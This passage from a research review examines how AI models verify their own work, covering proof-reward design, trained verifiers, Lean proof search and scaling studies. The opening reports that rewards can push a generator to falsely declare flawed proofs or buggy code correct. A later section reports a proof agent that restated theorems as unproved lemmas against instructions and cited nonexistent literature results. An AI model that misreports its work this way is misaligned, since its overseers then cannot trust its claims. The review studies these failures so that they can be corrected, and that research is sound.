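The formula can still reward unwarranted claims of success. Suppose the generator's proof is correct with probability *p* and otherwise worthless. Declaring it perfect earns *p* on average, and declaring it worthless earns 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*). The first is larger whenever *p* is above one half, so the generator does best by reporting whichever verdict is more likely. But to earn the full 0.24 for a correct verdict of "worthless", the generator must also describe a real flaw, while a claim of perfection needs no such evidence. If its descriptions of flaws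 earn only half marks, the break-even point falls to one third. A generator that cannot locate an error may then score higher by claiming success even when its proof is probably wrong.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a harsher version of this trade-off. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and calls it either correct or buggy. "Correct" always earns a reward *b*, even on a faulty program. "Buggy" earns *r*, but only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. If such attempts succeed with probability *p*, reporting the bug pays better on average when

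$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their code models started with *p* = 0.735, so *r* had to be about 1.36 times *b* to reach the threshold. Honest verdicts did not collapse in the end in any run above the threshold, although some runs just above it first moved towards bluffing. Raising the reward for finding bugs much further caused the opposite error. When *pr*/*b* was 3, their two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs.

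DeepSeek's reward is safer than this as long as the verifier catches the flaw, because the generator then loses reward for falsely calling the proof perfect. If the verifier misses the flaw, the generator earns 1 for calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 for calling it worthless, so training discourages it from identifying flaws that the verifier misses.

### Replacing the human graders

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues first helped their experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses for each proof. They then noticed that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and automated the process:

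1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the system runs several meta-verification checks on it. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives 1. The system discards any remaining cases or sends them to experts.

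The method relies on repeated readings. If one reading has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 32 independent readings have about a 97% chance of catching it at least once. Kong and colleagues found a similar benefit when they accepted a proof only if all eight readings approved it. Their verifier then rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs, up from 77.0%, and still accepted 79.4% of valid ones, down from 81.4%.

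In the last two rounds of DeepSeek's training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no figures. If the verifier never detected a flaw in a proof, the proof would still receive a label of 1, and the next verifier would learn to accept proofs with similar flaws.

### What DeepSeek's scores show

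For the hardest problems, DeepSeek ran a large search in which the final generator did all the writing and checking. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

Human experts graded the competition results, but the system's own verifier graded two of the other tests.

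| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
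| 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | DeepSeek's verifier | Proofs improved with more rounds of revision |

These were very strong scores for late 2025. The best human score on the same Putnam was 90. Progress since then has been fast. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company behind the RedNote app became the first AI system to earn a perfect score at the IMO, according to Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

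The shortlist test is the most direct evidence that the generator learned to assess itself. The generator revised each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or reached the limit of eight attempts, and the team ran 32 such chains for every problem. The verifier scored the generator's top-rated proofs much higher than the average proof. But because training had rewarded the generator for matching that verifier's scores, this result shows only that it learned the verifier's standards, not whether a mathematician would share them.

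The expert-graded contests provide that outside check. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the three contests, and Shao and colleagues report that those solutions passed all 64 checks. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs. A model that readily approved bad proofs would have been unlikely to score this well. However, the model could solve most of these problems, so it had far fewer chances to approve a false proof than Aletheia had on open problems.

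The search also judges finished proofs in a separate step, whereas the original complaint was about a generator assessing its own proof in the same response. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the generator wrongly called its own proofs correct before and after training, which would measure the repair most directly. They also do not compare the generator with a copy trained without the self-assessment reward. Each round of generator training started from the trained verifier, so the generator may have kept the verifier's skill at judging proofs instead of learning it from the reward.

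In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) measured an average score of 57.9% for DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. Gemini 3 Pro itself scored 58.7%. The researchers also applied DeepSeek's cycle of writing, checking and revising to their own 4-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 40.0% to 54.0%, but it used about 17 times as many tokens. A large part of a high score can therefore come from this cycle rather than from the generator's first attempt.

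Qu and colleagues add that the training is hard to reproduce because DeepSeek did not release the data or reward functions and relied on human judgments at several stages. DeepSeek itself has reused the techniques in a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which used them to reach the gold-medal threshold at the 2025 international and Chinese olympiads, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

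### Learning from a better-informed copy

DeepSeek needed experts to grade both proofs and criticisms. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a way to train a verifier without human grades for its feedback. A model that cannot find the error in a solution on its own can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. The method uses this advantage to train the verifier.

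They run the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution. The student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(V(\cdot \mid x, y),\; V^{\star}(\cdot \mid x, y, y^{\star})\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

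*x* is the problem, *y* the attempt and *y*\* the reference solution. *V* and *V*\* give the student's and teacher's probabilities, and *D* measures how far apart they are. The last term, weighted by *λ*, rewards correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

The student improved when it learned from feedback it had written itself, but not when the researchers trained it to copy the teacher's feedback. They think a student trained to copy soon drifts from the teacher's wording when it writes alone, and has had no practice at continuing from there.

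In one example, a sequence begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The generator gave the limit as 1010, based on the plain average of the first 2020 numbers. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, but the trained verifier rejected it with the explanation that repeated averaging leads to a different limit. The correct answer is 1347, because the later starting numbers stay in the averages longer and so count for more.

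The trained verifier still gives some bad reasons. On a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the answer but criticised the generator for calculating an elapsed time of 140 hours, then calculated 140 hours itself. DeepSeek's second check is meant to penalise criticisms like this. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar reward, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's trained checker, but it had little effect on how much the feedback helped. That result does not show whether DeepSeek's own checker would have done better.

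Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier with Qwen3-8B as the generator, on mathematics problems that the generator solved in fewer than 20% of attempts. The generator wrote a solution and revised it for up to 20 rounds in response to the verifier's feedback. On the problems it could sometimes solve, the final success rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, the trained verifier raised the rate to 5.5%, up to twice what the untrained one achieved. The gains were larger on science questions, where accuracy in the hardest group was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

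Some of the benefit came from the criticisms rather than from more accurate verdicts. When the researchers supplied perfect verdicts, adding the untrained verifier's criticisms raised the final success rate by 5.2 points on the easier group, and the trained verifier's criticisms added another 3.2.

### Training the generator with feedback in the loop

In the next step, called verifier-in-the-loop training, the generator learns while the verifier stays fixed. The generator attempts a problem, receives feedback from the verifier and revises its solution, sometimes over several rounds. The reward still depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the verifier approves it, so the generator gains nothing when the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

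The researchers started with a generator that ordinary training on final answers could no longer improve. The table shows how often the generator solved a problem on its first attempt, without a verifier.

| Problems | Before training with feedback | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved by the original model | 10.7% | 14.7% | 37% |
| Sometimes solved by the original model | 36.7% | 47.7% | 30% |

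The same number of extra steps of ordinary training produced no gain, so more practice on the same problems does not explain the result.

Wu and Raghunathan had not expected first attempts to improve so clearly, since the generator could have earned its reward by writing a poor first solution and repairing it later. They suggest that learning from criticism teaches more general reasoning skills. The improvement may also have a simpler cause. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, ordinary training has no success to reinforce, but feedback turns some of those failures into correct final answers.

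Another comparison weakens the idea that the verifier passed on its standards. The researchers repeated the training with the generator acting as its own verifier. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the trained verifier supplied the feedback. Practice at revising, without a better verifier, was therefore enough to produce about four fifths of the gain. The trained verifier made more difference over 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy reached 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for the generator that judged itself.

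These experiments show that the generator became better at solving problems, but they do not measure whether it became better at judging solutions. Its reward depended only on final answers, unlike the reward that Chen and colleagues gave for verdicts alone. The self-judging run comes closest to testing its judgment. In that run, the trained generator gained 9.6 points between its first attempt and its twentieth revision, compared with 6.7 for the generator it started from. Better verdicts could explain the difference, but so could better use of criticism, and Wu and Raghunathan did not score the trained generator's verdicts separately.

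## Checking answers with programs and proof checkers

Every verifier described so far is a model that sometimes accepts wrong answers. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that language models should only propose answers, and that a sound verifier (one that never accepts a wrong answer) outside the model should decide which to keep.

Self-criticism improves a model's answers only if the model checks answers better than it generates them. Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, thinks people have two poor reasons for believing that models do. One is that humans often catch their own mistakes, which is weak evidence about models. The other comes from the theory of computation: for many puzzles, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. But that result applies to procedures that do the work in full. On his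 account, a language model reconstructs a likely answer from its training data whether it is solving a puzzle or checking a solution, so its verdict is also a guess.

He also asks who deserves the credit when a model eventually reaches the correct answer. A person who knows the solution and keeps prompting until the model produces it has selected the answer, perhaps without noticing. Having an outside program certify the answer removes the doubt about who deserves the credit.

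The proposal doesn't depend on his view that models only retrieve. A model that reasons well will still make mistakes, and Iyengar's formula showed that false positives put a ceiling on what repeated sampling can achieve. With a sound verifier every accepted answer is right, and the formula reduces to

$$S_N = 1 - (1 - s)^N$$

where *s* is the chance that one answer is right and accepted. This approaches 1 as the number of answers *N* grows, provided the model has some chance of solving the problem at all.

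### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the argument on GPT-4. They chose three types of task for which a program can check any answer:

- **Game of 24.** Combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring.** Colour the points of a network, using a fixed number of colours, so that no two connected points match.
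- **Planning.** Find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks (Blocksworld). A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the names of the actions and objects but keeps the same logic.

The researchers tested each of the three roles that one model can play in such a system: judging whether an answer is right or wrong, writing a critique that explains the error, and using a critique to produce a better answer. In the main experiment, GPT-4 did all three for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then gave the first two jobs to a program. In the last two columns of the table, GPT-4 received no criticism and no record of its earlier attempts, and it answered the same prompt repeatedly until the program accepted an answer.

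| Task | One answer | Self-criticism | Program: right or wrong only | Program: first error | 15 fresh guesses | 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-criticism lowered the score on three of the four tasks, but with 100 problems per task, only the drop in graph colouring is large. That score dropped because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the system discarded good answers and ran out of rounds on worse ones. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of colourings correctly, and rejecting all of them would have scored 76.4%. In Blocksworld, where self-criticism helped, it rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones.

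GPT-4's written critiques were also unreliable. In graph colouring, it cited connections that did not exist and often missed the real clash. Given arithmetic expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but judged only 79.1% to be correct, so it sometimes did the arithmetic properly and then gave the wrong verdict.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the criticism matters little. A majority vote among 15 answers, with no verifier, scored about the same as a single answer, which supports the first claim. The content of the criticism did matter little in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 68% for 15 fresh guesses, and feedback also helped in Game of 24.

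Repeated guessing also had limits. GPT-4 solved 16% of the colouring problems with one try and 40% with 15. If every problem had been equally hard, 15 tries would have solved 93%, but there were many that GPT-4 could not solve however often it tried.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the trained verifiers in the previous sections judge much better than it did. But the comparison still shows that a checker can be worse than no checker if it wrongly rejects good work.

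### The LLM-Modulo design

In LLM-Modulo, a general method proposed by Kambhampati's group, a language model generates a solution and an outside verifier tests it. The system returns the solution only if it passes. Otherwise, the system puts the verifier's feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again.

The verifier may be a collection of programs. Stechly and colleagues expect practical systems to use many partial critics, each testing one requirement, and to accept an answer when it passes every test. For a travel plan, one program could check that the trains connect and another that the total stays within budget. The guarantee then covers only the connections and the cost.

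Someone must also write down the rules that the critics apply. Kambhampati suggests using language models here too, to draft a description of the available actions, what each one requires and what it changes. People correct the draft, and conventional planning software then works from it. Any mistake they miss would affect every plan the software approves.

### Searching for proofs with Lean

The best current example of this division of labour is Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its compiler executes a proof step by step, tracks what remains to be shown, and accepts the proof when nothing remains. Lean applies fixed rules, unlike DeepSeek's and Aletheia's verifiers, which read ordinary prose and can misjudge it.

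Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used Lean to attack open problems at Google DeepMind. Their basic agent works in a loop:

1. A user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with the word "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean treats "sorry" as a temporary gap.
2. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasons about the problem and edits the file, adding intermediate results (lemmas) if it needs them.
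3. Lean compiles the file. If this fails, the error message goes into the model's next turn.
4. If gaps remain when the session ends, the model adds a note on what it learned, and the next session starts from that file.
5. When no gaps remain, a validator confirms that the proof compiles and that the agent has not improperly changed the theorem.

A fuller version adds AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems, and a shared pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can't rank these because it only checks whether a proof passes or fails. The team therefore had a cheaper Gemini model compare unfinished attempts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and used its ratings to choose which to develop. The model's judgement guides the search, but a mistaken rating can only waste effort and can't get a false proof accepted.

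The fuller agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, two of them 56 years old, for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. These problems had no published solutions to retrieve, so the results count against Kambhampati's description of what models do, though they support his advice on how to use them.

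The basic agent later solved the same nine problems, but at greater cost on the hardest. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit stronger models and Lean's feedback, but all four agents they compared received that feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The strength of the model clearly mattered, because the basic agent solved none of the nine when run with smaller Gemini models.

The failed attempts show the kinds of errors Lean guarded against. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other cases, it described an unproved lemma as an established result from the literature when no such result existed. A verifier that reads prose, like Aletheia's, might have accepted that description.

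Proof search of this kind has become cheap on easier problems. *Eureka* (2026), a free public service that completes Lean proofs, reports a cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts, on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Proof search has also succeeded on major open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Both results have proofs in Lean.

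### What an accepted proof leaves open

Lean establishes that a proof is correct for the theorem as written in code. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solved a 2014 problem in algebra and wrote the Lean proof with essentially no human help. According to the paper, once the proof compiles, someone must still check that the main statement and its definitions mean what the mathematician intended.

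A program can do part of this checking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on open conjectures, uses a tool called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the Lean statement that people already trust, using only permitted assumptions. This prevents a model from substituting an easier theorem undetected. Comparator cannot check whether the trusted statement is itself correct.

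Models often make errors when they write the formal statements to be proved. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates research mathematics into Lean and reviews the meaning of each main theorem. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all its statements compiled, but only about 57% to 62% kept the original meaning. A correct proof of one of the others would prove a different statement from the original.

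DeepMind's agent had the same trouble with statements that people had prepared. Erdős problem 125 is to determine whether a certain set of whole numbers has positive "density", a measure of the set's share of all whole numbers. The agent first proved a version that used the wrong definition of density, then solved the intended problem after experts corrected the statement. It also solved a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, but for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. For the number sequences, the team made the agent first prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known opening terms. This check catches many bad definitions, but the researchers still reviewed the results by hand.

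OpenAI's refutation passed a check of this sort. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. He also calculated that the paper's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This is not a flaw in the proof, because the theorem is about running time as inputs grow without limit, but it means the algorithm offers no speedup in practice.

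A checked proof may also explain very little. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an internal model, which also wrote a Lean proof of each. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the paper on one of these results dwells on routine setup and buries its central idea, and says the Lean proof gives him no understanding. Lean also doesn't test whether the model understands the result, and the model's interrogative understanding may not improve when the proof passes.

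A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests run it only on particular inputs and can miss faults that appear on others. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests on 2023, 2024 and 2025 but fails on 2100, which is not a leap year. Stroebl and colleagues found this problem at scale, in programs that passed a basic set of tests but failed a fuller one.

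Lean can express properties of programs as well as theorems, and a proof of such a property covers every input. But the property has to capture what the program should do. If a sorting program is only required to produce output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The requirement must also say that the output contains the same items as the input. Such an omission would be much harder to notice in the requirements for a hospital's booking system than in those for sorting.

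### Tasks that no program can check

Those who train verifiers reply that much of what people want from language models can't be stated formally. No program can decide whether a summary is fair, whether advice suits the person asking, or whether a story is coherent. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek needed a trained verifier to judge proofs written in prose. If only sound verifiers were acceptable, all this work would have to go unchecked or wait for a person to check it.

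Kambhampati agrees that nobody can write a sound verifier for tasks like improving an essay, but he warns that without one, a model's bad criticism can easily pass for good. He suspects that this is why so many early papers reported success with self-criticism. The warning is fair, but researchers can still test a model by comparing its verdicts on summaries and essays with people's. Human judgments cost more than running a program, and people will disagree with each other on some questions.

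Graph colouring is a good test of the two positions in cases where a program can check the answer. The checker is a short loop that compares the two colours at each connection. It makes no mistakes and needs no training data. A learned verifier could at best match its accuracy while using more computation, and GPT-4 was far less accurate. Learned judgement could still help to choose which partial colouring to continue, as the ratings did in DeepMind's proof search, but there is no reason to let it decide whether the finished colouring is correct.

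No such checker exists for the news summaries that West and colleagues used. A program could check a summary's length and confirm that every name in it appears in the article. The hard wrong summaries in that experiment would probably pass, because the researchers had swapped in names from the same article. Those summaries are wrong about who did what, which a program can't detect by comparing names.

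People noticed these errors, but GPT-4 did worse than random guessing at spotting them. So the summaries support the claim that some tasks need judgement, but they don't show that an ordinary model can supply it. A verifier trained on such summaries might do better, but its labels would have to come from people who had read the articles or from the researchers' record of which details they had swapped.

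## Whether better generation brings better judgement

GPT-4 missed the false details in those news summaries in 2023, and a newer model might catch them without any special training. If judgement improves whenever generation does, developers could skip most of the remedies and wait for the next model. Researchers have tested whether it does many times, and they disagree.

The studies also differ in what they measure. Some count how many of a model's verdicts are right, while others measure how much the verdicts add to what the model can already do. Verdicts can become more accurate while adding less, so two teams can study similar models and report opposite trends.

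### Two early tests

Jiang and colleagues measured generation and judgement on the same scale by comparing a random answer from a model with the one it picked as best. A model that picked at random would score about the same on both. The table gives some of the results for models from 2023 and 2024, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Task | Random answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
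| Llama 2 7B | Trivia | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Trivia | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | School mathematics | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | School mathematics | 93.6% | 94.3% |

The stronger models chose slightly better. Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained on nearly every task, though by about two points at most.

Small gains don't prove that a model judges badly. If all its answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, choosing among them changes nothing, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the models had both right and wrong answers to choose from. GPT-4 could have gained at most 6.4 points in mathematics. The results also depended on which wrong answers the models saw. When the researchers replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, choosing beat generating by a wide margin. West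 and colleagues saw the same effect with their easy and hard summaries.

In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) had three models answer 905 trivia questions and grade other models' answers to them. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and graded 80% correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 79% and 62%. PaLM-2, an older Google model, was more accurate at grading (70%) than at answering (66%).

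The numbers in each pair aren't on the same scale. Since GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, a grader that accepted all its answers would have been right about 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 scored only 78% and 79% when they graded GPT-4. Much of GPT-4's shortfall in grading came from Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model that often added new questions to its answers. GPT-4 graded 64% of Vicuna-13B's answers correctly, compared with 88% and 87% for the other two models' answers.

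Results on individual questions are more revealing. GPT-4 did not mark 7.7% of its own right answers as correct. On the questions it had answered correctly, it misjudged about a fifth of the answers it graded, mostly by rejecting right ones. In 45 other cases, GPT-4 had been wrong and another model right, and GPT-4 accepted the right answer in 35 of them. Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4's verdicts are not based on its knowledge. But GPT-4 may have recognised answers that it could not recall, or it may have accepted any plausible answer.

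### How the gap changes with scale

Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models of many sizes before they were trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The gain from filtering answers by these judgements showed no clear trend with model size. When Qwen-2 wrote out its reasoning and scored each answer from 1 to 10, filtering added 2.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.1 for the 72B model.

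A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gain on each question by the room left for improvement:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(\text{filtered}) - J_x(\text{unfiltered})}{1 - J_x(\text{unfiltered})}\right]$$

Here *J_x* is the share of right answers to question *x*, before or after filtering. Raising that share from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors. Raising it from 90% to 92% removes a fifth, although the gain in percentage points is smaller.

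On mathematics problems, this relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, if the model reasoned in writing before giving a score. When the researchers instead used the probability of the word "Correct" as the verdict, even some models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained nothing. The best-known evidence that judgement improves with scale therefore depends on dividing the gap by the remaining errors and on how the model is asked for its verdict.

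Almost no method improved very small models. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* reports a similar failure for a 1.5B model. The study tested whether the model judged reasoning better than it generated it, using 51 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 tries each. The model failed every criterion set in advance. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also describes a size threshold. A 1B model often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them, while models of 12B and above came closer to the results they could get with true labels. Other teams have reported self-improvement at 1.5B and 3B, so the threshold probably varies with the task and the model family.

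Song and colleagues also changed the generator and the verifier separately. The gain was larger with a larger verifier but smaller with a larger generator, because the larger generator's errors were harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same tendencies. When a model judges its own work, a new model is a better judge than the old one, but its mistakes are also harder to detect.

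Lu, Teehan and colleagues measured the balance between these effects across 37 models and nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). Their "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. The table shows example calculations of this gain for two invented models that judge their own answers.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
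|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers it accepts | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong answers it accepts | 30% | 60% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82% | 92% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 82% | 94% |
| Verifier gain | 22 points | 4 points |

The stronger model gives more correct verdicts, mainly because it has more right answers to accept. It catches only 40% of its errors, compared with 70% for the weaker model, and filtering by its verdicts improves the results much less. The gain is also smaller as a share of the possible improvement, at about 36% for the stronger model and about 55% for the weaker one.

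The real models followed a milder version of this pattern. Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts and were more useful as judges of models from other families. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained no more from judging themselves than weaker solvers did. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving scores by an average of 35.4 points, while their gain from self-verification fell.

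This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues offer an explanation. Newer models often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from self-verification. These phrases are a rough guide, since a model can write "Let's verify" and still miss the error, as one did with 222. But if the explanation is right, some of the improvement in judgement appears in the generation score, so a test that subtracts that score will miss it.

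### Choosing among eight answers

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured how often a model picks a right answer from among its own. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, wrote eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems. At least one answer was right on 47 problems (54.7%), and the model picked a right one on 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it chose a wrong answer despite having written a right one.

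Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of its "headroom". Headroom normally means the distance between the accuracy of a single answer, here called *a*, and the accuracy of perfect selection. In that case

$$\frac{41.9 - a}{54.7 - a} = 0.36$$

which gives an *a* of about 34.7%. Perfect selection would have added 20 points to the accuracy of a single answer, and the model's own selection added 7.2.

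This result is a positive gap by Song and colleagues' definition, because the model's judgement improved on its generation. Jain calls it a cliff because he compares it with perfect selection. Both descriptions are correct, but they give opposite impressions of the model when read alone.

Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. The stronger generator of the two left more points unrecovered, and Jain concludes from this that the cliff widens with capability. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and unrecovered points are a poor measure of judgement. A model that captures 20 of a possible 40 points leaves more unrecovered than one that captures none of a possible 10, yet it is clearly the better judge.

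An outside verifier helped only when it was at least as capable as the generator. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model from another family added 3.5 points, and a weaker one lost 2.3. With 86 problems, those differences are only three problems and two problems, so they would be weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the larger experiments by Song and colleagues and Lu and colleagues.

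### Models that grade their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a consistency test much like Li and colleagues'. They had models write true or false examples of concepts, such as slant rhymes, and then judge their own text. Their incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, so 0 means perfect agreement and random verdicts would produce a score of 1. The middle column of the table comes from their other experiment, in which models that had defined a concept correctly had to produce an example under set conditions.

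| Model | Failed to produce a valid example | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 62% | 0.13 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at producing examples, but its verdicts contradicted its own text about 30% of the time. Qwen2-VL was worst at producing them and contradicted itself only 6% or 7% of the time. Being better at producing examples therefore did not make a model's verdicts agree more often with its own text, though Qwen2-VL probably agreed with many of its own bad examples.

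A second test gave a different ranking. Each model started from an exam question it had answered correctly and wrote five related questions. It then wrote answers, some meant to be correct and some slightly wrong, and graded them. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the lowest incoherence on the first test at 0.03, scored 0.66 on the same scale, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 0.36. A model that tries to write a slightly wrong answer may write a correct one by accident, which would account for some of the mismatches. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give people the same tests.

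### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to judge facts before they learn to generate them. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. They then tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm the right one, and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training.

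All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. With more training, recall usually caught up, although in one small model it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

The team then rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. When asked to recall a fact, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted the old one too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real news rarely does either.

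They looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using records that the web covers to different degrees. When asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time.

Recognition has an advantage here because guessing at a yes-or-no question succeeds half the time. Recognition accuracy averages 84% (the mean of 80% and 88%), which the model could reach by recognizing 68% of the scores and guessing at the rest. Correcting for guesses reduces the lead over recall from 34 points to 18.

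Recall and recognition both improved when facts were more widely covered. The gap between them closed for recent share prices, which many pages repeat, but never fully closed for lottery numbers. More reasoning effort hardly changed recall or overall recognition, which makes sense if the limit is how often the fact appeared in training. So a better model needs no special training to judge answers about well-covered facts, but it may recognise an answer about an obscure fact without being able to produce it.

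Song and colleagues had found almost no gap on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering its own answers added at most 0.3 points. The two results are compatible because in the basketball test a person supplies the right score and the model only has to recognise it. When a model filters its own answers, the right one may not be among them, and the model has no further knowledge with which to reject a wrong one. A model that recognises facts it cannot recall can help a user who already has a candidate answer, but that ability does little to help the model improve itself.

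### What remains of the conflict

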